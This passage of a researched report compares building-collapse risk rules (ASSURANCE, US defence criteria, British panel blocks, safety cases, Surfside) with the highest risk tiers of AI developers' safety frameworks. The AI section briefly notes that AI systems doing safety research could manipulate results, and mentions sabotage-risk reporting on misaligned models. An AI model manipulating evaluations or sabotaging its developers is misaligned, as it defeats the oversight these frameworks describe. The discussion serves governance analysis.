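| Break in a 4-inch pipe | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
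| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 |
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 |
| Failure of the lorry unloading arm | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 |

Some of the causes were mundane. One team assumed that the plant used the 10-inch pipe for 20 hours a year, while two others assumed constant use, which alone makes a more than 400-fold difference. The length of pipe the teams considered also ranged from 10 to 900 metres. Anyone with the plant's drawings and operating records could settle most of these differences.

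Other causes would be harder to remove. The teams took failure rates from different databases, and sometimes took different rates from the same database. They disagreed about which causes of failure to include, and about whether to increase the standard rates to allow for corrosion and vibration.

The estimates of harm also varied. For a pressurised tank bursting in unfavourable weather, one team put the distance within which the gas could kill at least 1 per cent of people at 570 metres, and another put it at 3,800 metres, which gives a circle with 44 times the area. For a ship's tank spilling ammonia onto water, estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, because specialists did not yet agree on how much of the ammonia would dissolve and how much would evaporate.

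Lauridsen and colleagues also compared the teams' results with a Dutch limit on accidents that harm many people. For an accident expected once in 100,000 years, the limit is 10 people affected. The teams' figures ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team, so every team that did the calculation found the plant unacceptable. But the organisers had deliberately invented a dense population around it. If a tenth as many people had been affected, the range would have been 2 to 200, and the teams would have disagreed on whether the plant was acceptable.

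The seven teams agreed much better on which dangers mattered. All seven found the most important hazards, and the six that used probabilities ranked them in much the same order. For example, all six put the sudden rupture of a road tanker among the least likely accidents. The seventh team ranked the hazards very differently because it counted the barriers to an accident without considering how reliable each one was.

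These results support using risk assessment to find hazards and decide which to tackle first. They give much less support to using it as a pass-or-fail test. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, considers it fairly arbitrary to compare a risk assessment's results with a target unless the assessors first agree on methods and inputs.

The stadium stand in the earlier example shows why. Its estimated chance of total collapse was 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, compared with CEN's illustrative limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵. If several teams assessed the stand and their estimates spread around that figure by a factor of 12, the smallest spread for any accident in ASSURANCE, they would range from about 0.5 × 10⁻⁵, half the limit, to 6 × 10⁻⁵, six times the limit.

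Testing how sensitive an answer is to a team's own assumptions may not reveal how much other teams' answers would differ. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range for its own estimate was much narrower than the range of estimates across teams.

Simpler assessments have the same difficulty. In ASSURANCE, teams interpreted words such as "likely" and "catastrophic" differently. The matrices that Way recommends for ordinary Class 3 buildings depend on such words, unless the engineer first assigns numbers to them.

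### Are buildings easier to assess than chemical plants?

In some ways, the consequences of a building collapse are easier to predict than those of an ammonia release. Ammonia can drift for kilometres, and the harm depends on the wind, the ground and the dose people breathe in. A collapse mostly harms people in or beside the building, so the number of occupants puts a rough upper limit on the deaths. Engineers can also calculate fairly well whether a frame would survive the loss of a column, although falling debris is much harder to model. The differences over lethal distances in ASSURANCE therefore probably overstate the uncertainty about the consequences of a collapse.

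The ASSURANCE teams' frequency estimates differed by factors of 12 to 25,000. Estimates for buildings are likely to be worse, because structural engineers have far fewer failure records to draw on than chemical engineers do.

The teams visited the plant only once, and a longer stay would have cleared up some misunderstandings. But someone assessing a new building before it is built has only drawings to work from. The teams also had nothing to gain from a low result, unlike a designer or client.

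Nobody seems to have published a similar exercise for a Class 3 building. In 2011 British engineers were doing these assessments in widely different ways, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement than in ASSURANCE. A trial in which five or six firms assessed the same set of drawings would cost little compared with a stadium, and would answer the question better than an analogy with an ammonia facility.

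### The American checks

The Department of Defense issued interim guidelines on progressive collapse in 1999 and 2001, as part of a programme to reduce mass casualties in attacks. The guidelines were meant to stop damage from spreading, whatever its cause, while separate guidance dealt with specific threats (Marchand, Stevens and colleagues, *UFC 4-023-03*, 2006). The department's *UFC 4-023-03* (2005) turned the guidelines into full criteria. It adopted a suggestion the engineers Ellingwood and Leyendecker had made in 1977, to use ties for normal buildings and explicit checks for more important ones.

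The department rewrote the criteria in 2009 and last amended them in June 2024. They applied to all its new buildings of three or more storeys.

| Risk category | What the designer must do |
|---|---|
| I: buildings with few occupants | Nothing extra |
| II: ordinary inhabited buildings, including housing | Either provide ties throughout and strengthen the ground-floor columns or walls at and next to the corners; or carry out removal checks |
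| III: buildings whose failure would endanger many people | Carry out removal checks and strengthen all ground-floor columns or walls around the perimeter |
| IV: essential buildings, such as those needed after a disaster | Provide ties, carry out removal checks, and strengthen all ground-floor columns or walls around the perimeter to a higher standard |

The strengthening, called enhanced local resistance, gives a column and its connections enough shear strength (resistance to being cut across) that the column bends before it snaps. In Category IV, the designer must base the strengthening for columns on at least twice the bending they would undergo in a design for gravity loads alone, or 1.5 times for walls.

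The checks don't always accumulate from one category to the next. A Category III building needs everything in the second option for Category II, but not the ties in the first. In Category IV, the designer has to use all three methods. The department also has a Category V for missile defence and other assets whose loss would be a national catastrophe. Under the 2024 amendment, these buildings follow the fixed checks for Category IV rather than the systematic risk assessment mentioned earlier.

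The department relied on fixed checks because it held that there had been too few progressive collapses to estimate the probability of any particular hazard. In its view, a risk assessment therefore "reduces to a consideration of consequences". The risk category already reflects the consequences, so there would be little left to assess. A designer who had strengthened a building against a known bomb threat still had to meet the collapse requirements in full.

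ASSURANCE supports the department's doubts about probabilities. But the teams identified and ranked the main hazards without agreeing on how often each would occur, so an assessment can still be useful when the data are poor. For example, a designer can recognize the danger of putting a gas kitchen under a full spectator stand without knowing exactly how often gas explosions occur.

The General Services Administration, which manages offices for civilian federal agencies, has separate guidelines. The 2013 version uses much the same removal check as the Defense Department, but whether a building needs it depends on its federal security level, which reflects the threat to the occupants as well as the size of the building. A redundancy rule also requires the members that would carry the load after a column is lost to be spread over the height of the building, so that the structure does not depend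 on one very strong floor.

### A flexible standard and an inflexible user

The United States had no national standard devoted to disproportionate collapse until the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) released ASCE/SEI 76-23. ENR's *Historic Standard Expected to End Debate on Disproportionate Collapse* reports that the standard took ten years to write. Joseph Main of NIST, who sat on the committee, said the aim was to keep a load nobody had designed for from bringing down the whole building.

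According to the publisher's description, ASCE's *Standard for Mitigation of Disproportionate Collapse Potential in Buildings and Other Structures* lets engineers choose their own solution as long as the building performs as required, and guides them in assessing the risks. It covers both specific threats and damage from an unspecified cause. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, it also covers existing buildings and sets out how other engineers should review a design.

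In January 2026 the Defense Department retired UFC 4-023-03 and adopted the ASCE standard, but removed much of its flexibility. The Department of Defense's *Structural Engineering* (2023), as amended that month, replaces the standard's chapter on risk assessment with a fixed matrix so that all projects apply the same priorities. It also deletes the scenarios for specific threats to ensure that every building gets the proper minimum protection.

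The matrix assigns each building to one of the standard's design categories, A to D. In Category C, the designer assumes damage to any one main member on the perimeter or within reach of the public, and nothing else may collapse as a result. In Category D, the designer assumes the same for any one main member in the building, and must also assume damage to two main members at once on the perimeter and in public areas. An independent engineer hired by the government then reviews the design.

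For the highest category, the department makes the same check harder by increasing the damage that the building has to survive, rather than by adding a margin of strength. This partly closes a gap in the usual removal check, which leaves out accidents that destroy neighbouring columns together.

ASCE would have allowed part of the building to collapse in some cases. The department rejected this because the designer would then have to analyse the partial collapse, which is extremely complex according to the standard's commentary. The European rules, by contrast, accept a limited collapse in Class 2b buildings.

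The new rules also drop ties as a general method. Designers can rely on cable action only in new buildings of cast-in-place concrete, or in existing buildings where strengthening the beams in bending would be extremely difficult, and an independent engineer must review the result. The department considers cable action well proven in cast-in-place concrete. This fits the tests described earlier, in which cast-in-place frames hung from their reinforcement far better than precast ones.

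The department has since marked this edition as cancelled too, so the details may have changed again.

### Replacing checks or adding to them

The British guidance allows a risk assessment to replace the fixed checks in the highest class, while the American rules make the fixed checks more severe. The difference matters most for hazards that nobody has thought of. If the assessor of a Class 3 building leaves out a hazard and has not kept the Class 2b measures, the design may have no protection against it. A building that can survive the loss of any two neighbouring columns has some protection against any hazard that might destroy them.

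Fixed checks protect only against damage that resembles a missing column or wall. A fault repeated in every joint, like the poor mortar at Ronan Point, could weaken the alternative routes for the load along with the original one. The Defense Department addresses this by requiring inspectors, in every category above A, to examine the main members as thoroughly as they would in a frame designed to resist earthquakes.

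A risk assessment costs more than looking up a tie force, but it can save money on the building. An assessor may find that bollards would protect the building better than stronger beams, or that a hazard is too remote to matter. Fixed checks can waste money on buildings that don't need them. According to WBDG, every new three-storey building had to comply with UFC 4-023-03, no matter how far away vehicles had to stop. The matrix also takes into account whether the building is inside a guarded perimeter, and the department expects substantial savings.

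The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Clarification of Policies and Guidance Associated with Disproportionate Collapse* (2026) says that the change will noticeably reduce the number of projects that need measures against disproportionate collapse, and that less protection means accepting more risk. If a project is already well into design, the team must consult its security planners and record a formal decision before switching to the new rules.

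An error in a fixed rule affects every building the rule covers, but one amendment can correct it everywhere. The matrix of 14 January 2026 put air traffic control towers in Category D. The department decided that this was too cautious for towers on airfields with a second guarded entrance, and on 30 January it exempted those with fewer than six inhabited storeys and moved the taller ones to Category C. An error in a Class 3 assessment affects only one building, but other engineers may never hear of it.

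Fixed checks are also easier to review. A second engineer can remove the same column, apply the same loads and compare the results. To review a risk assessment properly, the engineer has to look for missing hazards, question the data sources and repeat many of the judgements. Even so, fixed checks leave some room for argument. The department complains that some designers arbitrarily label members that would carry load as "secondary", meaning that the members play no part in resisting collapse, and reports that this has led to costly mistakes.

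Both methods can be abused, but abuse is harder to detect in an assessment. If a designer reduces the probabilities of the hazard, the local damage and its spread to a third each, the calculated probability of a large collapse falls by a factor of 27. The frequencies in ASSURANCE varied so much that each choice could look reasonable on its own. With fixed rules, an inspector can count the storeys, though a developer might still stop at 15 or argue that a mezzanine is not a storey.

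A risk assessment is a stronger requirement when it is added to fixed checks, and can be a weaker one when it replaces them. The Defense Department uses it only to add protection. A project team can use its own risk assessment to justify bollards, stricter access control or stronger columns, but not to go below the matrix's requirements. An over-optimistic assessor may therefore miss a useful improvement, but can't remove the minimum protection.

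British engineers who keep the Class 2b measures in a Class 3 building get much the same result, although Approved Document A does not require them to. The arrangement is harder to apply to a cable-supported roof or a stand on a few large columns, which could hardly survive the loss of a main support. The designer of such a structure has to replace the fixed checks with something else and justify it. Independent review is most valuable for these structures, because the fixed checks no longer set a minimum that the design must meet whatever the risk assessment concludes.

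## What happens when a building, or what is known about it, changes after approval?

A designer chooses a building's class and checks its robustness before anyone moves in. Over the following decades, owners add storeys and change how rooms are used, steel rusts, and drawings go missing. Engineers may also learn that a type of joint is weaker than they thought. For most of the time since Ronan Point, British law required a new check mainly when an owner altered a building. Since 2023, landlords of tall blocks of flats in England have also had to maintain a written case that their buildings are safe.

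### When an owner has to check again

The Building Regulations 2010, which contain Requirement A3 on disproportionate collapse, apply when somebody carries out building work or changes a building's use in certain ways. After an extension or major structural alteration, the whole building must meet the structural requirements, unless it failed them before, in which case the work must not make it worse. For example, adding a storey to a four-storey block of flats moves it from Class 2A to Class 2B. The designer then has to provide vertical ties or check the loss of each wall, even though the existing structure was not designed for either.

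A change of use triggers the structural requirements only if the building becomes a hotel, an institution such as a hospital, or a public building such as a theatre, or if it was previously exempt from the regulations. A five-storey office that becomes a hospital moves from Class 2B to Class 3, and the owner has to show that its structure complies. A four-storey office that becomes a shop moves from Class 2A to 2B, but the owner doesn't have to show this unless the conversion includes structural work.

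These regulations impose no new duties when a building decays or more becomes known about it. Councils have separate powers over dangerous buildings, but they can use those powers only if somebody notices the danger.

### The panel blocks after 1968

The circulars of 1968 were an exception. Under them, engineers went back to check whether already approved blocks could withstand a pressure of 34 kN/m² with piped gas or 17 kN/m² without it. Apps reports in *A final reckoning* that the government neither supervised the work nor paid for it. Some owners strengthened their blocks properly, some did it badly, and some did nothing.

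In 2017, Southwark Council in London discovered how little it knew about four of its tower blocks on the Ledbury Estate. The 14-storey towers were built between 1968 and 1970 by Taylor Woodrow-Anglian, which also built Ronan Point. After the Grenfell Tower fire in June 2017, residents reported cracks up to 30 mm wide. Arup found that the cracks did not endanger the structure, because they were gaps between panels that carried no load from the floors. The council then asked whether the towers could survive a gas explosion.

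The records gave some reassurance but little detail. BRE's 1985 report on Taylor Woodrow-Anglian buildings had put Ledbury in a group with larger, reinforced wall joints and judged the design "likely to be adequate". It advised owners to confirm this only if they wanted additional assurance. According to Arup's *Structural Robustness Assessment for Large Panel System Tower Blocks with Piped Gas* (2017), a search of four archives found no construction drawings, but did find receipts for £53,700 of "remedial" works from 1968 and 1969, with no description of the work.

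In August, specialists cut into the concrete in two empty flats. They found the interlocking steel that BRE had described in the joints, but detected no steel in the load-bearing walls. Arup concluded that the walls would fail at 34 kN/m² and even at 17 kN/m², and that more than 15 per cent of the floor above would then fall. The BRE handbook by Matthews and Reeves requires a block to pass at least one of three tests, which are adequate ties, enough strength to withstand the standard pressure, or another route for the load. The towers failed all three. Southwark turned off the gas, and the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Findings from the Ledbury Estate* (2017) warned other owners that past strengthening work might need review.

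Removing the gas halved the required pressure, but the towers still did not comply. Engineers opened up 19 flats that autumn, and Arup's *Structural Assessment of Bromyard, Peterchurch, Sarnsfield and Skenfrith House* (2017) gives the results for the lower pressure.

| Part of the tower | Withstands 17 kN/m²? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Floors | No | Too little steel |
| Outer load-bearing walls | Only while every floor stays in place | The floors hold the walls against the outward push |
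| Internal load-bearing walls from level 8 upwards | No | No steel, and too little weight above to hold them firm |
| Most internal load-bearing walls lower down | Yes | More weight above |

An explosion pushes on every surface of a room at once, so the floors would fail and leave the outer walls without support. The upper storeys were weaker because, as at Ronan Point, the joints depended on the weight above them. The concrete and steel were in good condition, and the towers met the modern wind code. The weakness had been there since the towers were built, and nearly fifty years of ordinary use had not revealed it.

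Arup proposed strengthening most of the floors, all the external wall panels and all the internal walls in the top six storeys. Later investigations in one tower, by then empty, found that the work would have to be more extensive, according to Inside Housing's *Sombre residents fear Ledbury Estate towers face demolition*. In October 2019 the council began reconsidering what to do with the towers.

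### How many blocks remain

England still had 740 high-rise panel blocks in early 2025, according to figures the Building Safety Regulator gave Inside Housing for *Revealed*. Of these, 350 had a gas supply, and 202 of those had no record of the strengthening recommended after Ronan Point. Apps and Brack report another 192 blocks in Scotland, 59 of them with gas, in *Hidden documents shed new light on the UK's first building safety crisis*.

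The work may have been done even if the record is missing. Islington Council, for instance, told Apps and Brack that surveys had found its 17-storey Ilex House, which has gas, to be structurally sound. But Ledbury shows that a favourable entry in an old report doesn't prove that a building is strong, so owners have to open up the walls to check.

Assessing an existing block is slow and expensive. The housing association Gentoo spent £1 million on surveys that required empty flats and holes in the concrete. Its 18-storey Londonderry Tower in Sunderland, which has had no gas for many years, failed all three tests. Flounders, in *Housing providers cannot tackle the problem of LPS blocks alone*, estimates that strengthening one of Gentoo's blocks would cost about £15 million and demolishing one about £5 million, although the residents of a demolished block would also need new homes.

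Londonderry Tower would be in Class 3 if it were built today. But the handbook's tests for existing panel blocks come from the Class 2B rules, whatever the block's height. An old tower could therefore pass on its ties alone, without the systematic risk assessment that a new tower of the same height needs.

### From a single approval to a safety case

The Building Safety Act 2022, which Parliament passed in response to the Grenfell fire, requires a building-specific study for old towers too. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) explains that a higher-risk building is at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contains at least two homes. The explanatory notes to *Part 4* of the Act define building safety risks as risks to people in or near the building from the spread of fire or from structural failure.

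Every such building has a principal accountable person, usually the company or council that owns or manages it. This person has to register the building, assess the two risks, take reasonable steps to control them, and write a safety case report. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms have long written safety cases, and some AI developers now do too.

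The second change of method in the British rules is that risk assessment continues after approval. Class 3 buildings have required a systematic risk assessment since 2004, but it can end when the building is approved. Under the 2022 Act, those responsible must reassess the risks at regular intervals, whenever they have reason to think the last assessment is out of date, and whenever the regulator tells them to. A leak that reaches the reinforcement, or the discovery of a fault in similar buildings, can now be a reason to reassess.

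The regulator can also review the safety case by directing the principal accountable person to apply for a building assessment certificate. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, that person then has 28 days to apply and commits an offence by failing to do so without a reasonable excuse. Mondaq's *Keeping Pace With Building Safety In England* describes the certificate as confirming that the legal duties were met at the time of assessment, so an owner who has one must still keep the safety case up to date.

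The threshold for needing a safety case does not follow the consequence classes. A seven-storey block of flats in Class 2B needs one, but a 30-storey office tower in Class 3 does not, because it contains no homes. The regulator reviewed the definition in 2025 and recommended no change, because it judged that the definition reflected the available evidence of risk (the government's *Progress report*, 2025).

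### What the regulator has found

The regulator began calling in buildings in April 2024, and panel blocks without proof of strengthening were among the first. By early 2025 it had received safety cases for 180 of the 202 blocks with gas and no strengthening record, but had not yet certified any panel block. According to Cross in *You've identified LPS buildings on your estate*, many landlords of panel blocks learned that their reports were incomplete. Some then waited for the regulator's comments before paying for more surveys or repairs, which left the dangerous buildings unchanged.

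Only 22 of the first 66 decisions, which covered all types of higher-risk building, were favourable. By July 2026 the regulator had called in nearly 2,000 buildings. The proportion had hardly changed, with 66 per cent of that year's applications refused. Inside Housing's *BSR changing approach to building assessment certificates after two-thirds refused* reports the regulator's explanation that applicants often concentrated on complying with a process and gave too little evidence that they were managing safety effectively.

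The refusal figures combine fire and structural safety, and some applicants were residents' companies run by volunteers who struggled with the requirements, so the figures don't show that two-thirds of the towers are close to collapse. Assessments also took twice as long as the regulator expected. It now plans clearer guidance and calls in new buildings only when necessary, which leaves owners to find more of the problems themselves.

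In October 2026 that work exposed a serious danger at Royal Gateway, a complex of five residential buildings in Canning Town, the same part of London as Ronan Point. *The transfer slab crisis deepens* (Apps, 2026) explains that engineers reviewed the drawings while the managing company was preparing its safety cases. They became concerned about the transfer slabs, thick concrete floors that carry the load from columns above to columns in different positions below. On 21 October they inspected the site and found one slab visibly sagging and cracking. The three buildings on it had to be emptied within days, leaving 211 residents homeless.

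The danger in such a slab is that it can fail suddenly by punching shear, in which the concrete breaks around a column and the column pushes through. Gowling WLG's *Transfer Slab Safety* (2026) reports that the regulator knows of no British building that has collapsed because of punching shear in a transfer slab, and that it thinks most of these slabs are probably adequate. Nobody can tell whether Royal Gateway would have collapsed. But the engineers' concern began with the drawings, and without the safety cases there might have been no reason to look at them again.

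### Champlain Towers South

Punching shear started a fatal collapse at Champlain Towers South in Surfside, Florida. The block dated from 1981 and had 12 storeys, a penthouse and 136 flats in all. Early on 24 June 2021, when most residents were asleep, its middle and east parts fell and 98 people died. There had been no explosion, impact or storm.

NIST's *Video Transcript* (2026), which presents the technical findings of a five-year investigation, reports that the failure most likely began in early June, three weeks before the collapse. A connection between a garage column and the pool deck failed first, and a second failed about a week before the collapse. The surrounding slab carried the extra load for a time. Meanwhile, a gate on the deck dropped by less than half an inch and jammed, then dropped by about an inch, and water began to run down one of the garage columns.

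On the night of the collapse, neighbouring connections failed one after another across the deck. As the deck tore away from the tower, it damaged two joints that each supported a column carrying 13 storeys. Several minutes later the joints crushed, and the middle of the tower fell, pulling the east part sideways until its lower columns failed too.

The west part stayed up. A concrete wall stopped the collapse along one stretch of the boundary. Along the rest, the floors tore where the top of the slab had no steel, before they could break the connections at the next columns. The section without steel was an accidental version of the weak points planned for the Valencia test.

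Most of the weakness dated from the original design and construction. In some places the design provided less than half the strength the code then required. The builders set the upper reinforcing steel about 2 inches below the surface instead of three-quarters of an inch, and placed too few bars over the columns. Later, heavy planters, sand and paving added load. NIST found no specific event that triggered the collapse and considers corrosion the most likely final factor.

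An invented example shows why the original weakness mattered so much. Suppose a connection should be able to carry 200 kN but can carry only 120 kN, and the load on it is 90 kN. It holds for years. New paving then raises the load to 105 kN, and corrosion cuts the connection's strength by 15 per cent to 102 kN, so it fails. A properly built connection with the same paving and corrosion could still carry 170 kN.

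A larger margin would therefore have helped at Champlain Towers South, unlike at Ronan Point. A member-removal check on the drawings might have helped less, because it relies on the strength of the surrounding members, and these had the same faults as the connections that failed first. NIST has yet to publish its final report and recommendations.

Champlain Towers South was undergoing its 40-year structural review when it fell. Florida now requires inspections of buildings of three or more storeys at 30 years, or 25 near the coast, and every ten years after that, according to FOX 13 News' *Surfside condo collapse*. A 2022 law also made owners' associations save for major repairs, though AP (2026) reports that legislators later gave them more flexibility after residents faced large bills. An inspector can see cracks and rust, but an engineer would have had to recalculate the deck from its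 drawings to find the building's design errors, and someone would have had to scan or cut into the concrete to find the misplaced steel.

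## What do AI safety frameworks demand at their highest risk tiers?

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Each level of ability is a risk tier that triggers particular duties, much as a building's consequence class does. The first frameworks were voluntary, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

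Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rates its models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it began rewriting in August 2026. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and this section describes the September 2025 version. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a chapter on safety and security, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's AI safety law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026.

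At the highest tier, a developer may have to keep a larger buffer by stopping further short of a dangerous ability, or add stronger versions of the safeguards it already uses. Or it may have to assess the model in a different way, for example with a safety case, an explicit model of the risk, or an outside review. Most of the documents combine these demands.

| Document | What triggers the top tier | Buffer | More safeguards | Different assessment |
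|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Models that could replace all its researchers, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | No fixed size since 2024 | Tighter security and monitoring, including of staff | Risk Report; outside review in some cases; a "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI's framework | "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research | No fixed size | Safeguards during development as well as at release; a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Little that the tier below does not already require |
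| Google DeepMind's framework | A "critical capability level", such as automating the work of an AI research team | Alert thresholds below the critical level | Stronger security for the model | Safety case before release, and before some large internal uses |
| EU Code | Tiers that each company defines | A safety margin of unspecified size | Whatever makes the risk acceptable | Written justification; independent evaluation, with exceptions |
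| SB 53 | No separate top tier | None | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Published risk assessments; disclosure of any outside evaluation |

### What puts a model in the top tier

OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it could open a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. In biology, for instance, a High model could help a novice make a known weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new one or could complete the whole engineering process without a person. In AI research, one sign of a Critical model is that it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

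Anthropic's highest threshold also concerns AI research. It applies if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and concedes that it has been difficult to apply.

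All these triggers describe an ability in words, so somebody has to judge whether a model has it. The EU and California start from the amount of computing used in training, which, like a building's storeys, is easier to count. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. These thresholds only determine which models and companies the rules cover. Developers still define the tiers, although a company that signs the EU Code must include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached.

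### A buffer below the threshold

A capability buffer is a safety margin. The developer acts while a model is still some distance below the dangerous level, in case the tests have underestimated its capabilities or it improves before the next round of tests.

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, set a buffer of six times the effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). The company repeated its tests each time effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. Suppose a model trained with 100 units of effective compute passes. If the buffer is sound, no model becomes dangerous below 600 units. The next test comes at 400 units at the latest, and effective compute would still have to grow at least 1.5 times to reach 600.

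To design such a test, researchers have to know how capable a model is when it is still a sixfold increase in compute away from being dangerous. In an invented example, a model is dangerous once it can solve half of a set of hard tasks, and a sixfold increase in compute usually raises the score from 20 to 50 per cent. The warning line is therefore 20 per cent. If that rise takes only a threefold increase, a model that scores just under the line at 100 units of compute has a dangerous successor at 300, before the next test is due at 400.

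Anthropic could not make such forecasts with confidence. In a review of the policy's first year, posted on its history page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought numerical predictions might become necessary later.

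The October 2024 version dropped the number and instead required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, supported by informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise buffer.

Sixteen months later, in February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research. However, it reported that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Its policy required a study of how a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might cause harm, but only for models above the threshold. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, moving to a different kind of assessment when it could no longer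 measure the buffer well.

Other developers still use buffers without a fixed size. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. The EU Code requires a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that work less well than expected, but each company chooses its size. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what other people could get the model to do.

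### More safeguards of the same type

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release and strong security during development. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards against severe harm throughout development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Both ratings require much the same two reports. The first describes the model's abilities. The second lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the remaining risk. This second report has some features of a safety case, but OpenAI already requires it at High.

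The most distinctive requirement at the Critical level of OpenAI's framework is that the company halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had no such standard, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Anthropic's recommendations become stricter in a similar way. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends restrictions that are hard to get around, quick detection of misuse, and basic protection against theft of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For models that could help create new weapons, it recommends similar measures "to a higher standard", so that even a well-funded team could not reliably defeat them. This would probably require security at about the fourth of the five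 levels defined by the think tank RAND. At the highest threshold, the precautions also cover Anthropic's own staff, including the chief executive.

The value of a list of safeguards depends on how well the safeguards have to work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's framework, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A building code would have the same gap if it required ties without giving the force they must resist.

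OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic can likewise consider rivals' models when it justifies going ahead, but if they play a major role in the justification, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision. Building rules differ in that they don't let a designer leave out structural ties because a neighbouring building has none.

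### Arguments, reports and outside reviewers

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each future level of ability would require. The company now considers such lists too rigid. It recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not lead to catastrophe, and leaves open how the developer does so. At the highest threshold, AI systems may have done much of the research behind the argument and could have manipulated the results. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of evidence and a careful study of whether the evidence is suspect.

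This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will determine the pace of development.

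Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model above the highest threshold and cannot yet make the strong argument. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make the argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

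Anthropic's firmer commitments concern what it publishes. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which covers the possible threats, the evidence about its models, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. At least one outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model above the highest threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees an almost complete version of the report. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish an opinion within 30 days. The trust can also request a review at other times.

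The chief executive and another Anthropic officer decide whether the assessment is good enough, so a reviewer can disagree in public but cannot block a model. In August 2026, Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Google DeepMind's framework has the closest equivalent to the safety cases that British landlords now write. Before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, Google's own reviewers assess a detailed analysis of how the risk has been reduced to a manageable level. They do the same before large-scale internal use of models with the most advanced AI research abilities.

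Companies that sign the EU Code must explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so they know when to reassess. Independent evaluators must test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, publish summaries of its risk assessments, disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and report serious incidents to the state. California does not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

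These rules can still widen what a company examines. OpenAI left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. In May 2026 it announced another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). The new document has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control.

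### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

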